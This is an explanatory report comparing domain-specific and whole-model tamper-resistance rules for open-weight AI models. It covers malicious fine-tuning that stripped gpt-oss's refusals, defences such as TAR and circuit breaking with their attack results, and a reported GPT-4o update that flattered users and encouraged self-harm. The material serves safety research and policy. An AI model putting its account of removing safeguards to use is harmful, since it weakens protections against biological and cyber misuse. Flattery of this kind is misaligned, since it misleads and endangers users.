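# Domain-specific and whole-model tamper-resistance requirements for open-weight AI models

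## Open weights, dangerous-capability thresholds and tampering

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or trained parameters, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Developers build safeguards into these models, usually by training them to refuse requests for dangerous help, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove those safeguards. Researchers use "tampering" to mean changing a released model's weights or the internal activations it computes as it processes text. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the effort, data and computation needed to remove it this way. A government or developer may require a model with dangerous capabilities to have some degree of tamper resistance before its weights are published, and must then decide which safeguards the requirement covers. A domain-specific requirement covers only the safeguards in the field where the model is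 dangerous, such as biology, while a whole-model requirement covers every safeguard in the model.

An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. The weights alone are still very useful. People can run the model on their own machines without sending data to its maker, adapt it to a task, and count on it being the same model next year. Mozilla mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Some safety research also needs direct access to weights.

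### Pretraining, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. In pretraining, the developer runs text through the model, trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for a current one, and after each batch adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The weights come to encode grammar, organic chemistry and Python because each improves the predictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites several studies indicating that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

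Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) instead freezes each original weight matrix *W*, trains two thin matrices *B* and *A* beside it, and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, which is under 1% of that. LoRA therefore needs far less hardware and produces a small file that is easy to share. Adding *BA* into *W* afterwards gives an ordinary model with no separate LoRA matrices.

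Refusal training is one use of fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with refusals, and trains the model to produce the refusals. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model for declining harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. This training produces a propensity, or a tendency to behave in a certain way, which is different from whether the model knows a given fact.

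Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to remove a refusal or restore a dangerous ability. Benign fine-tuning has an ordinary purpose, such as teaching the model a company's product catalogue, but it can accidentally weaken safeguards.

### What publication takes away

A company that keeps its weights closed controls every user's access to the model. It can check who its customers are, monitor traffic, run separate filters on inputs and outputs, ban users, and patch or withdraw the model. The leading developers' safety plans rely heavily on these measures.

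Filters, monitoring and recall do not reliably work once a model's weights are published. A filter that ships alongside an open-weight model is a separate program, and the user can choose not to run it. Nobody can monitor for misuse on a private machine. Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem with recall by comparing two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people were downloading it more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded copies. Taking down a model's download page does not affect existing copies, but it still slows the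 spread, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights, and people do modify weights for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A rule about tampering can therefore only require that it take substantial resources, and the rule must specify how much.

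### Thresholds, one domain at a time

The companies that build the most capable models publish frameworks for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. They group risks by hazard domain, a field in which a model's help could cause severe harm. Each domain has one or more capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the extra safeguards are required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means using AI to speed up AI research. Its two main thresholds are High and Critical.

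Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good current example of how a threshold can be worded. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as in force on 2 December. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. A model crosses the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

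OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry resembles Anthropic's lower one. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework, reproduced in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, applies this level to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, beyond what tools available in 2021 gave them. The wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

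Anthropic would consider its AI research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress ran at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Although this threshold doesn't involve a weapon, the worry is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

A model can have quite different capability levels in different domains, and a developer may rate those domains more than a year apart. In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for an upcoming model, Astra. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws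 in many well-defended real systems without human help. Less than four weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, OpenAI's first Critical designation.

The protections for these thresholds mostly assume closed weights. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic lists classifiers that screen conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. Each of these depends on the company keeping control of the model. For the higher threshold, it recommends that developers make catastrophic misuse unlikely even through "stolen or modified model weights". Once weights are published, anyone can get them without stealing them, so an open-weight developer whose model crosses a threshold can use very few of these protections.

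### Why refusals come off cheaply

Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests without erasing the knowledge needed to answer them. The training examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and training adjusts the weights to produce those refusals. A small change is enough, because the model only has to recognize a certain kind of request and begin its answer differently. Most of what it learned about virology in pretraining, for example, remains in the weights.

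*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage by Jain and colleagues (2023), who write that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact underneath. A little further training on a relevant task brings the hidden ability back. Someone can therefore remove a model's refusals by training it on a modest number of examples in which it answers instead of refusing, without having to teach it any biology.

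O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier safeguards designed to resist tampering, which are harder to remove than ordinary refusals, and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred fine-tuning steps, often fewer. In their own attacks, each step used about 30,000 tokens. At that rate, 300 steps use about 9 million tokens, less than 0.002% of the 550 billion used to train the research models they attacked, which were small by current standards. According to AISI, the tamper-resistant fine-tuning of 2025 could be undone in minutes with dozens of examples.

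Sometimes an open-weight model has few safeguards to remove. In 2026 tests described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mostly those involving reverse engineering. The testers got their answers by asking again a few times, without changing the weights.

Deeply embedded knowledge is a problem for defenders too. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it hard to remove or substantially change what a model has already learned. This is a major argument for filtering hazardous documents out of pretraining data.

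### How far open models trail

All this matters more because open-weight models are only months behind the closed models that cross thresholds first. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

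In cybersecurity the lag looks somewhat longer than Kimi's three months. In July 2026 AISI compared models on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the tasks and one nearly seven months older on the networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, but cautioned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the latest measurement, in which an open-weight model whose weights came out in November performed comparably to a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concludes that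 the gap has broadly held while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

These figures cover general ability and hacking, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, so the lag of open-weight models in biology is less certain. If a lag of four to seven months also held for the level OpenAI assigned to Astra in September 2026, an open-weight model would reach that level between January and April 2027. This extrapolation is rough, and a jump in closed models may take longer to copy than steady progress, but it still leaves little time to write a rule.

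Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. Tests show that the model crosses the biology threshold but stays well below the thresholds for cybersecurity and AI research. The model also refuses to write malware, help with fraud or produce sexual material about children, but the developer knows that a short run of fine-tuning would remove those refusals. The same was true of the developer's previous model, which it published and which crossed no threshold. Before it releases the new weights, does the developer have to make only the protection against biological misuse resistant to tampering, or all the model's other refusals as well?

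## What each requirement demands

The developer's answer depends on which rule applies. Writing both rules in a few symbols reveals some choices that are easy to miss in plain English.

Let *M* be the model that the developer wants to publish, and let *U* be the same model built without the safeguards. Let *a* be one modification that a downloader could make to *M*, and let *a*(*M*) be the resulting model. The budget *B* is the data, computation and money that a downloader is assumed to have, and *A*(*B*) is the set of all modifications that fit within it. This set includes leaving *M* unchanged, which uses none of the budget. Both rules apply to a given *B*, and how large it should be is a separate question.

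For each hazard domain *d*, the score *c_d* measures how much dangerous help a model gives, and *τ_d* is the capability threshold. Say that *U* crosses a threshold if some modification in the set brings its score to *τ_d* or beyond. The domain-specific requirement is then:

> For every domain *d* whose threshold *U* crosses, the maximum of *c_d*(*a*(*M*)) over all *a* in *A*(*B*) is below *τ_d*.

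In words, nobody with budget *B* can turn the published model into one that is dangerous in that domain.

The whole-model requirement needs another kind of score. Let *s_j* measure how well safeguard number *j* works, for instance the share of requests for help with fraud that the model refuses, and let *σ_j* be the lowest acceptable value. The requirement is:

> If *U* crosses any threshold, the minimum of *s_j*(*a*(*M*)) over all *a* in *A*(*B*) is above *σ_j*, for every safeguard *j*.

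A model fails the whole-model requirement if an attacker can defeat even one safeguard with little effort. Someone also has to list the safeguards and set a minimum level of tamper resistance for each. The domain-specific requirement avoids this work because it needs only the thresholds that developers already publish.

The whole-model requirement includes the domain-specific one only if it scores the biology safeguard by capability, as the margin *τ_d* − *c_d* with a floor of zero. Suppose the score is a refusal rate instead. A model that still refuses 95% of dangerous biology requests after an attack might give expert help with the other 5%, and it would then pass the whole-model requirement but fail the domain-specific one. The rest of this section assumes that the safeguard is scored by capability.

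Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering a whole science or engineering domain out of the training data can make safeguards more durable, but that filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as refusing harmful requests, does not. Filtering might therefore satisfy the domain-specific requirement, but a developer facing the whole-model requirement would need other techniques as well.

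Neither rule limits the harm that protection does to honest users. A developer could pass both by publishing weights that stop working whenever anyone trains them. Adaptability is the missing quantity. For an ordinary task *t*, fine-tune *M* and *U* in the same way on the same data, measure the performance *p_t* of each, and subtract:

> *g_t* = *p_t*(*U* after fine-tuning) − *p_t*(*M* after fine-tuning)

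A gap of zero means the protection does not reduce performance on that task. The gap can vary a lot between tasks, so the average may be small even when one group of users, such as vaccine researchers, loses a lot of performance. The gap is also hard to measure for a full-size model. If the safeguard is a data filter, *U* is a second model trained from scratch on the unfiltered data, and few developers would pay for that just for comparison.

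### Removed knowledge and limited capability

The domain-specific requirement has two similar-sounding versions. The knowledge version requires the developer to have removed dangerous knowledge from the model. The capability version, which the formula above expresses, requires the model's capability to stay below the threshold after the strongest attack, even when the model can use tools such as a web browser.

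A tester can use an exam to check a requirement worded in terms of knowledge. WMDP-Bio, for example, is a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Its questions have four options, so random guessing yields a score of about 25%. A requirement worded in terms of capability takes much more work to check, because someone has to mount a serious attack on the model and then measure what it can help a person do.

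A model can pass the domain-specific requirement and fail the whole-model one, as this example with invented figures shows. The model scores 26% on the exam, so its developer can fairly say that the knowledge is gone. On a capability scale from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 60, it scores 20 as released and 38 after a team fine-tunes it to comply with every request and to reason carefully about experiments. The team then connects it to a web browser and trains it to search well. It finds the relevant papers, works out which method suits the available equipment and explains why a step failed, and its score rises to 66. The biology now comes from the web, so the model would still score close to 26% on the exam without the browser. A later section on retrieved documents covers how far this happens with real filtered models.

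A model can also fail a requirement worded in terms of knowledge and pass one worded in terms of capability, if it has learned a lot of textbook virology but cannot help a novice get an experiment to work. A rule that mentions only "dangerous biology knowledge" would block that model and allow the one with the browser.

### A model over the line in biology only

The developer from the end of the previous section has put a lot of work into the biology safeguard and has given the model ordinary refusal training for everything else. The figures here are invented. Each capability is scored from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 60, and the whole-model requirement is that each refusal rate be at least 90%.

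| | Unprotected twin, strongest attack | Published model, as released | Published model, strongest attack | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology capability | 72 | 15 | 52 | below 60 |
| Cybersecurity capability | 44 | 40 | 44 | below 60 |
| AI research capability | 31 | 30 | 31 | below 60 |
| Fraud requests refused | 0% | 98% | 3% | above 90% |
| Malware requests refused | 0% | 97% | 4% | above 90% |
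| Requests for sexual material about children refused | 0% | 99% | 6% | above 90% |

Under the domain-specific requirement, only the biology row matters, because the twin crosses only the biology threshold. The strongest attack brings the published model to 52, which is under 60, so the developer can publish. Under the whole-model requirement, the three refusal rows matter too. The model fails all three, and the developer can't publish unless it fixes them all.

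The developer's previous model had the same weak refusals, but its twin scored only 57 in biology, so neither requirement applied to that model. Under the whole-model requirement, the new model's fraud refusals block its release because its biology score changed, although the refusals are no weaker than before. One reason to want this is that a more capable model may be more harmful in every way at once, though one could object that fraud has nothing to do with virology.

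The table also shows why the definitions apply the thresholds to the twin. The finished model's highest biology score under attack is 52, so if a regulator tested only that model, it would cross no threshold, the whole-model requirement would not take effect, and the developer could publish it with refusals that anyone can remove. A finished model that did cross the biology threshold would fail on its biology safeguard, however robust its other refusals were. The two rules would therefore pass and fail the same models. A whole-model rule has a separate effect only if its trigger is what the model could do without its safeguards. When the safeguard is a filter, the developer has to estimate that from a smaller pair of models or from an earlier release.

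Neither requirement counts a loss of adaptability against a model unless the regulator adds a ceiling for it. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes both the twin and the published model to sort contracts, and they score 88 and 87, a gap of 1 point. A hospital fine-tunes both to read microbiology reports, and they score 84 and 71, a gap of 13 points. The developer then builds another version whose refusals all stay above 90% under attack. This version satisfies both requirements, even though it scores only 70 after the law firm's fine-tuning, 18 points below the twin.

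### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers and regulators seldom state a requirement's scope explicitly, so readers have to infer it from what a developer tests and what it releases despite the results. The most detailed public case is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as it could, a procedure called malicious fine-tuning.

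The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. This amounts to choosing a *B*. They then used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

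After removing refusals, the team went further in two domains. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it in-house data, laboratory protocols from the internet in which it had to find errors inserted by OpenAI's o3 model, and public biology test sets, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

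The biology training worked. One test, built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, asks long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version passed the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the published weights would have revealed almost nothing about the maximum in the formula. However, the fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even with extra training aimed at that weakness. It scored one point higher than a version of o3 that did not refuse on one of OpenAI's biology tests, and lower on the others. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

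The cybersecurity training changed little. Every version of gpt-oss matched or trailed o3, and all the models scored zero unless they had hints when they had to attack a simulated network from start to finish. The original gpt-oss refused none of these tasks, so refusals had not been holding its scores down. The browser also helped little. The model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and what it found moved the task forward only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too early. Newer models have since far surpassed both o3 and the best open models of the time, so the scores are weak evidence of what fine-tuning would do to a model today, though the method still applies.

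OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company examined whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. This check applies the inequality in the domain-specific requirement, in its capability wording, to two of the three domains that OpenAI tracks. Wallace and colleagues left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was not close to High there and a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

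OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI had not maliciously fine-tuned the other models, so the true difference may be smaller.

Neither requirement as defined above compares a model with others. Such a comparison has a weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical without any one of them looking like a big step, so they recommend weighing absolute risk too. In the op-ed *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise the whole test for relying on "a moving target"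 and internal frameworks, and for lacking outside oversight. "A moving target" fairly describes the comparison with other open models. It fits the High threshold less well, since that did not move with each competitor's release, although OpenAI wrote it and can rewrite it.

OpenAI released gpt-oss after its own team had shown that someone could remove the model's refusals almost completely. The model would have failed a whole-model requirement, but no such requirement would have taken effect, because gpt-oss crossed no threshold even after malicious fine-tuning. The release is therefore consistent with both a whole-model rule and a domain-specific one, and it does not show what OpenAI would require of the fraud refusals in a model that did reach High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High eventually, and they suggest that developers will then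 need "methods to prevent users from tuning the model towards certain tasks". The words "certain tasks" are a small hint that they have selected domains in mind rather than every safeguard.

A whole-model rule would also have had to settle which safeguards it covers. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in a web page or document for the model to follow. That safeguard mostly protects the person running the model, so it is not obvious whether it should have to survive that person's own fine-tuning. Someone drawing up the list of *s_j* would have to decide.

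The fine-tuned gpt-oss answered written biology questions very well but stayed below the High capability threshold, so it would probably have failed a rule requiring that dangerous knowledge be absent while passing one that limits only capability. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. In a comparison with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

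Testing finds only the best attack that the testers tried, not the true maximum over *A*(*B*). Wallace and colleagues list several attacks they did not try, including further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out and more elaborate software for coordinating the model's work. A score below the threshold is weaker evidence when the margin is small and the testers had little time.

### The EU Code and tiered release

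The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from part of Article 53. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not apply to models classified as carrying systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. An open-weight model near the frontier therefore does not get the exemption.

To help developers comply, the EU published a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, developers set separate tiers for each systemic risk and adopt mitigations robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the Code recommends core technical safety measures for open and closed models alike. For open models, the Code emphasizes building safeguards before release,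 documentation, and warning downstream users about risks.

Setting tiers separately for each risk fits the domain-specific requirement more naturally than the whole-model one. But if a model reaches a high tier for biological weapons, the tier structure alone doesn't determine whether the safeguards against other systemic risks must also withstand fine-tuning. A chapter on systemic risk is unlikely to cover a refusal to help with petty fraud, so even a broad reading of the Code would not include "every safeguard" in the formula's sense.

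*Beyond the Binary* argues against treating release as a choice between open and closed. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want the degree of openness to depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Under the approach described in their op-ed, evaluators would assess the risks of a model at a given capability level and decide whether it can be released safely, or which safeguards it needs first. More advanced systems would face stricter conditions, and in high-stakes domains developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

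In their op-ed, Özcan and colleagues assign each model a tier according to how advanced it is. This is closer in spirit to the whole-model requirement, but they do not say whether the stricter conditions cover every safeguard. They mention tamper-resistant designs and techniques that selectively erase risky knowledge, without tying either to a tier. The model in the worked example, which is dangerous in biology and ordinary elsewhere, has no clear tier until somebody decides whether to base the tier on its most dangerous domain or its general ability.

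They argue for a common standard partly because, in mid-2025, one company could freely publish a model of a kind that another considered too dangerous to release. They mention Meta, which had published its most advanced models with open weights and no public assessment against its own safety framework.

### Meta's framework and Muse Spark Open

Meta introduced a rewritten version of that framework on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers catastrophic risks in three domains: chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control (in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system). For each domain, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. The thresholds depend on whether a model would substantially contribute to one of those scenarios, and Meta rates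 models at one of three levels: critical, high, and moderate or lower.

Meta's framework matches the definitions above in several details. Meta typically rates a model before applying safety mitigations, which is close to testing *U*, and the rating determines the mitigations required before deployment. Meta then assesses the remaining risk. Assessors are supposed to look for the upper bound of risk, using the software and tools available in the planned deployment, so the framework uses a capability wording. The framework explicitly covers open releases, and Meta commits to updating its published report when a model moves from closed to open.

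This structure suggests a domain-specific scope. Meta reports ratings and mitigations for each domain, while a separate document, the model spec, describes how its models should behave more generally, including what they should refuse. Meta also promises to evaluate how well its models follow the spec, but this promise doesn't require refusals to survive tampering.

Meta applied the framework to the first Muse Spark, a closed model from April 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the model probably reached the high category in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta added several layers of mitigation, reported very strong refusals on hazardous chemistry and biology tasks, and used the model to run its Meta AI assistant.

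Six months later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a model from the same family (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (15 October 2026) says that the company gave the model additional safety post-training because open weights carry their own considerations. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says that the model met the thresholds Meta's framework requires for release. It calls this framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the April text may no longer be the current version.

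Meta doesn't say in the announcement whether safeguards "across risk categories" cover only the catastrophic domains or a wider set of refusals. It also doesn't say there whether it measured the safeguards on the weights as released or after an attempt to remove them by fine-tuning, and it refers readers to the model card and a forthcoming evaluation report for details. This matters because the first model in the family probably rated high in biology without its safeguards. OpenAI's team used more reinforcement learning to remove the same kind of safeguard, post-training, from gpt-oss. Whether Muse Spark Open meets the domain-specific requirement depends on how capable it is in biology after its safeguards have been removed in this way.

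Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, proprietary. Meta encourages developers to adapt Muse Spark Open to their own purposes, and released it with support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in TorchTitan, a training library from the PyTorch project. Developers who do this will make the sort of changes that *A*(*B*) contains, and most of them will have no interest in preserving or removing the safeguards.

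## Making every safeguard resist tampering

Because filtering does not make refusals durable, a developer under the whole-model requirement has to train the finished model so that its safeguards survive further training by other people. Some methods simulate attacks and adjust the model until the safeguards withstand them. Others try to make harmful fine-tuning too slow or too damaging to be worthwhile.

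### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

The best-known method that simulates attacks is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. This is either refusal training or unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. The safeguard can be fragile at this stage. TAR then hardens it by repeating three steps:

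1. Inner loop: copy the current weights *θ* and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would. Each simulated attack lasts 64 training steps.
2. Score the attacked copy with a tamper-resistance loss, *L_TR*, which is low when the attack has failed.
3. Outer loop: change the original weights *θ* slightly, in the direction that would have given the attacked copy a lower *L_TR*. Then discard the copy and start again from the new *θ*.

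The team ran the outer loop 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusals. Calculating the outer step exactly would take a lot of computation, because it requires tracing how a small change in *θ* alters all 64 steps of the attack. TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed amount *Δ* added to the weights, so that attack(*θ*) = *θ* + *Δ*. It then finds the change that would improve the attacked copy and applies it directly to *θ*.

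A model with scrambled weights would resist tampering very well and be useless, so the full objective has a second term for ordinary ability:

> Minimize over *θ*: *λ_TR* × the average of *L_TR*(attack(*θ*)) over the simulated attacks + *λ_retain* × *L_retain*(*θ*)

The two *λ* weights set the balance. On harmless text, *L_retain* adds the usual next-token prediction error to the squared distance between the model's internal activations and those it had before the hardening began.

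The choice of *L_TR* mattered a lot. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, after which it fell and stayed low. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded high entropy, so that the attacked copy would spread its probability evenly over many possible next tokens. For refusals, they used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, in this case the refusal over the harmful reply.

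The whole-model requirement concerns the worst result over every modification in *A*(*B*), while TAR's objective improves the average result over a small sample of them. The retain term protects only what the model can do as released, and no part of the objective rewards a model for being easy to fine-tune on ordinary tasks.

### Knowledge held better than refusals

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They ran separate experiments on hazardous knowledge, which is closer to the domain-specific requirement, and on refusals, which a whole-model requirement would also cover. In the table, the comparison model has no defence in the knowledge experiments and ordinary refusal training in the refusal experiments.

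| What the attack tried to restore | Comparison model, after attack | TAR model, after attack | Ordinary ability, comparison model | Ordinary ability, TAR model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology knowledge (test accuracy) | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry knowledge (test accuracy) | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity knowledge (test accuracy) | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |
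| Compliance with harmful requests | 72.5% | 63.9% | 8.1 out of 10 | 6.3 out of 10 |

The knowledge figures are average scores on WMDP's multiple-choice questions after 24 to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Guessing gives 25%. TAR did very well by this measure. RMU, a standard unlearning method, had lowered the biology score to 31.2%, but the same attacks raised it back to 64.9%.

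The refusal result is much weaker. After five attacks, the TAR model still complied with nearly two-thirds of the harmful requests on average, only 8.6 percentage points fewer than the model with ordinary refusals. It would fall far short of the refusal rate of at least 90% required in the previous section's worked example. Its score on a ten-point conversation test also fell by almost two points. In the knowledge experiments, scores on general questions outside the restricted subject fell by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over the three domains.

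### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

In 2024, Zou and colleagues developed circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, which changes a model's internal activations when it is producing something harmful. The developer runs harmful text through the original model and records its activations, *r₀*. Training changes the model so that its activations on the same text, *r*, point in an unrelated direction. The loss is max(0, cos(*r*, *r₀*)), where the cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A second loss term keeps activations on harmless conversations close to the original ones. When a prompt tricks the model into starting a harmful answer, the answer tends to break down into nonsense.

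Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but it has an attacker in the loop, as TAR does. For each harmful request, the program searches for a small disturbance *δ* to the activations that makes the model most likely to comply. It then trains the weights so that the model refuses anyway:

> Minimize over *θ* the maximum, over all *δ* no larger than *ε*, of the loss on the safe answer when *δ* is added to the activations

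This takes less compute than TAR because finding *δ* doesn't require 64 steps of training. The hope is that a model that refuses despite many internal disturbances will also refuse under unanticipated attacks.

Neither method simulates fine-tuning, which leaves both vulnerable to it. In the refusal experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues, the circuit-breaking model complied with 84.8% of harmful requests after the attacks, more than the model with ordinary refusals. It had kept almost all its conversational ability, scoring 8.0 out of 10.

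### Blocking fine-tuning itself

Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models in 2023. They applied a two-loop procedure similar to TAR's to a small BERT-style language model, which classifies text instead of writing it. The model could still learn to identify a person's profession from a biography, but learning to identify the person's gender became much harder. In their 2024 paper SOPHON, Deng and colleagues applied the idea to small image classifiers and image generators. They called it non-fine-tunable learning, meaning that the model keeps its original skill but adapting it to a restricted task takes about as much effort as training a new model.

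SEAM, a 2025 method for chat models, is more literally "self-destructive". *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes it as a safeguard that makes harmful fine-tuning backfire. Training ties harmful and ordinary behaviour together, so fine-tuning the model toward harmful answers also damages its general ability, leaving the attacker with a compliant model that isn't much use.

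*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, which slows training by increasing the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error changes as the weights move. Gradient descent needs a learning rate of roughly 1/*L* to remain stable, where *L* is an upper bound on the curvature. SpecDef picks a few weight matrices, multiplies their largest singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches its inputs) by a large factor, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but *L* becomes huge. A learning rate small enough to be stable is then too small to change the rest of the model. The procedure takes under 15 seconds on ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

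Rosati and several others had already set out, in *Immunization against Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks* (2024), four conditions that a model should meet before anyone calls it immune:

- Resistance: an attacker with a given budget cannot train the model to be harmful.
- Stability: the model keeps its ordinary abilities as released.
- Generalisation: the resistance extends to harmful data that the developer did not use when building the defence.
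- Trainability: users can still fine-tune the model on harmless tasks about as well as before.

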